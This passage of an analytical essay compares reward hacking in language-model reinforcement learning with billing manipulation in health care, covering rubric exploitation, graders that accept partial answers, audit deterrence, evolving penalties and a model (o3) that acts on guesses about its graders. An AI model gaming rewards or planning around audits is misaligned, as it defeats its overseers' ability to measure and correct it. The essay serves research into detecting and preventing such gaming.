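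**Tracking several outcomes.** Models exploit checklists even though they cover many outcomes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the judge that set the rewards with a stronger judge not used in training. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell by 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps. When the researchers randomly dropped about half of the checklist items at each step, so that the model could not rely on any single item, the score still fell by 16.4 points. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra component of a reward gives a model something new to exploit.

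Outcomes that are kept out of the reward are more useful. The stronger judge and the physicians' criteria both revealed a decline that the training score did not show. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong grader was not enough when the checklist left out important faults. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges who did not see it preferred the original. In Wang and colleagues' simulated hospital, audits shifted gaming from the codes to the choice of patients, which is another reason to monitor what the payer does not reward.

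### Where trainers and payers differ

A developer can record every step of every rollout, run a task again from the start and apply a new rule to all later attempts at once. Medicare cannot repeat a patient's admission to check a diagnosis, and it took three years to phase in its new formula for insurers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use this control over training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. A language model periodically reads rollouts, looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage and writes penalties for them, which a judge then applies to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the original reward alone eventually lowered results on outside tests, whereas the evolving penalties allowed longer training and gave better results. Developers have a large advantage over Medicare in correcting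 gaming, but only for faults that a reader of the rollout can recognise.

Providers can also change their behaviour before they are audited, and this deterrence produced most of the savings in Shi's study. A model in training learns mainly from the hacks that an audit catches, so the threat of a penalty has little effect until the developer applies it. This is a reason not to rely on rare audits with severe penalties. Developers do have an advantage, because a model that doesn't know the audit rule cannot plan around it, whereas hospitals can learn which patient stays attract auditors. That advantage may shrink if more models learn to act on guesses about their graders, as OpenAI's o3 did.

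Law and professional norms restrain providers but not models. Chang and colleagues note that upcoding is illegal, although penalties are so rare that its cost to an insurer is hard to estimate. A model cannot lose a licence or be prosecuted, so in this respect agents may game measures more readily than providers do.

Training before reinforcement learning can partly take the place of norms. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number puzzles that Li and colleagues used, removed every hack from the examples used to train a model before reinforcement learning. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, though the puzzles still allowed it. A payer has no comparable way to shape a hospital's habits before the hospital sees the prices.

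A hospital auditor reads charts that the hospital wrote, but a strong verifier of code can run the program instead of relying on the model's description of it. Health care is therefore too pessimistic a guide to coding tasks. The verifier's advantage mostly disappears when the product is writing, such as medical advice. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, or inferred a statement that the answer never made. The weak and strong graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger grader reading the same text is not a truly independent source.

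Finally, hacking that a model learns on one task may spread to others or lead to worse misconduct, as in Anthropic's experiments. A milder form of this spread occurred in health care, where for-profit hospitals recorded more complications across all diagnoses, not just the best-paid ones. A payer can reasonably tolerate some false codes if catching them would cost more than it saves. Tolerating hacks is riskier for a developer, because the harm may spread beyond the task. But the effects of penalties spread too. In *Countdown-Code*, larger penalties on the puzzles reduced hacking from 38 to 15 per cent on one set of programming problems and from 14 to 3 per cent on another.

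### How far to rely on the comparison

The argument against relying on health care is that a developer who had studied nothing else would have made avoidable mistakes. The deterrence formula suggests that a heavy enough penalty can make up for rare audits, but group-relative training limits how much a penalty can do. Medicare's experience makes reducing the weight of inflated items seem sensible, but this did not help in the one closely comparable test. Checking the groups with the fewest passes worked best in Li and colleagues' experiments, but nothing in health care points to it. It is also easy to find a matching case in health care once an AI result is known, so such a match is weak evidence. Developers can often run the relevant experiment in hours, so they have little reason to rely on an analogy.

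Three warnings from health care held up in AI training, even though models learn very differently from providers. A payer that only takes back its money does not reliably deter gaming, a more accurate measure can make performance look worse, and a score can rise while an unrewarded outcome declines. Provider studies also cover years of adaptation to real payments and audits, whereas Li and colleagues' runs lasted 40 steps.

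Developers can learn from health care which failures to test for, but it is a poor guide to settings such as audit rates or penalty sizes. Where AI experiments exist, developers should trust them over the analogy. The comparison deserves more weight on long or open-ended tasks without a strong verifier, because there the developer's position is closest to the payer's. But health care has the fewest proven remedies for those tasks, since its clearest improvements came from records that the rated party did not write, such as pharmacy claims.
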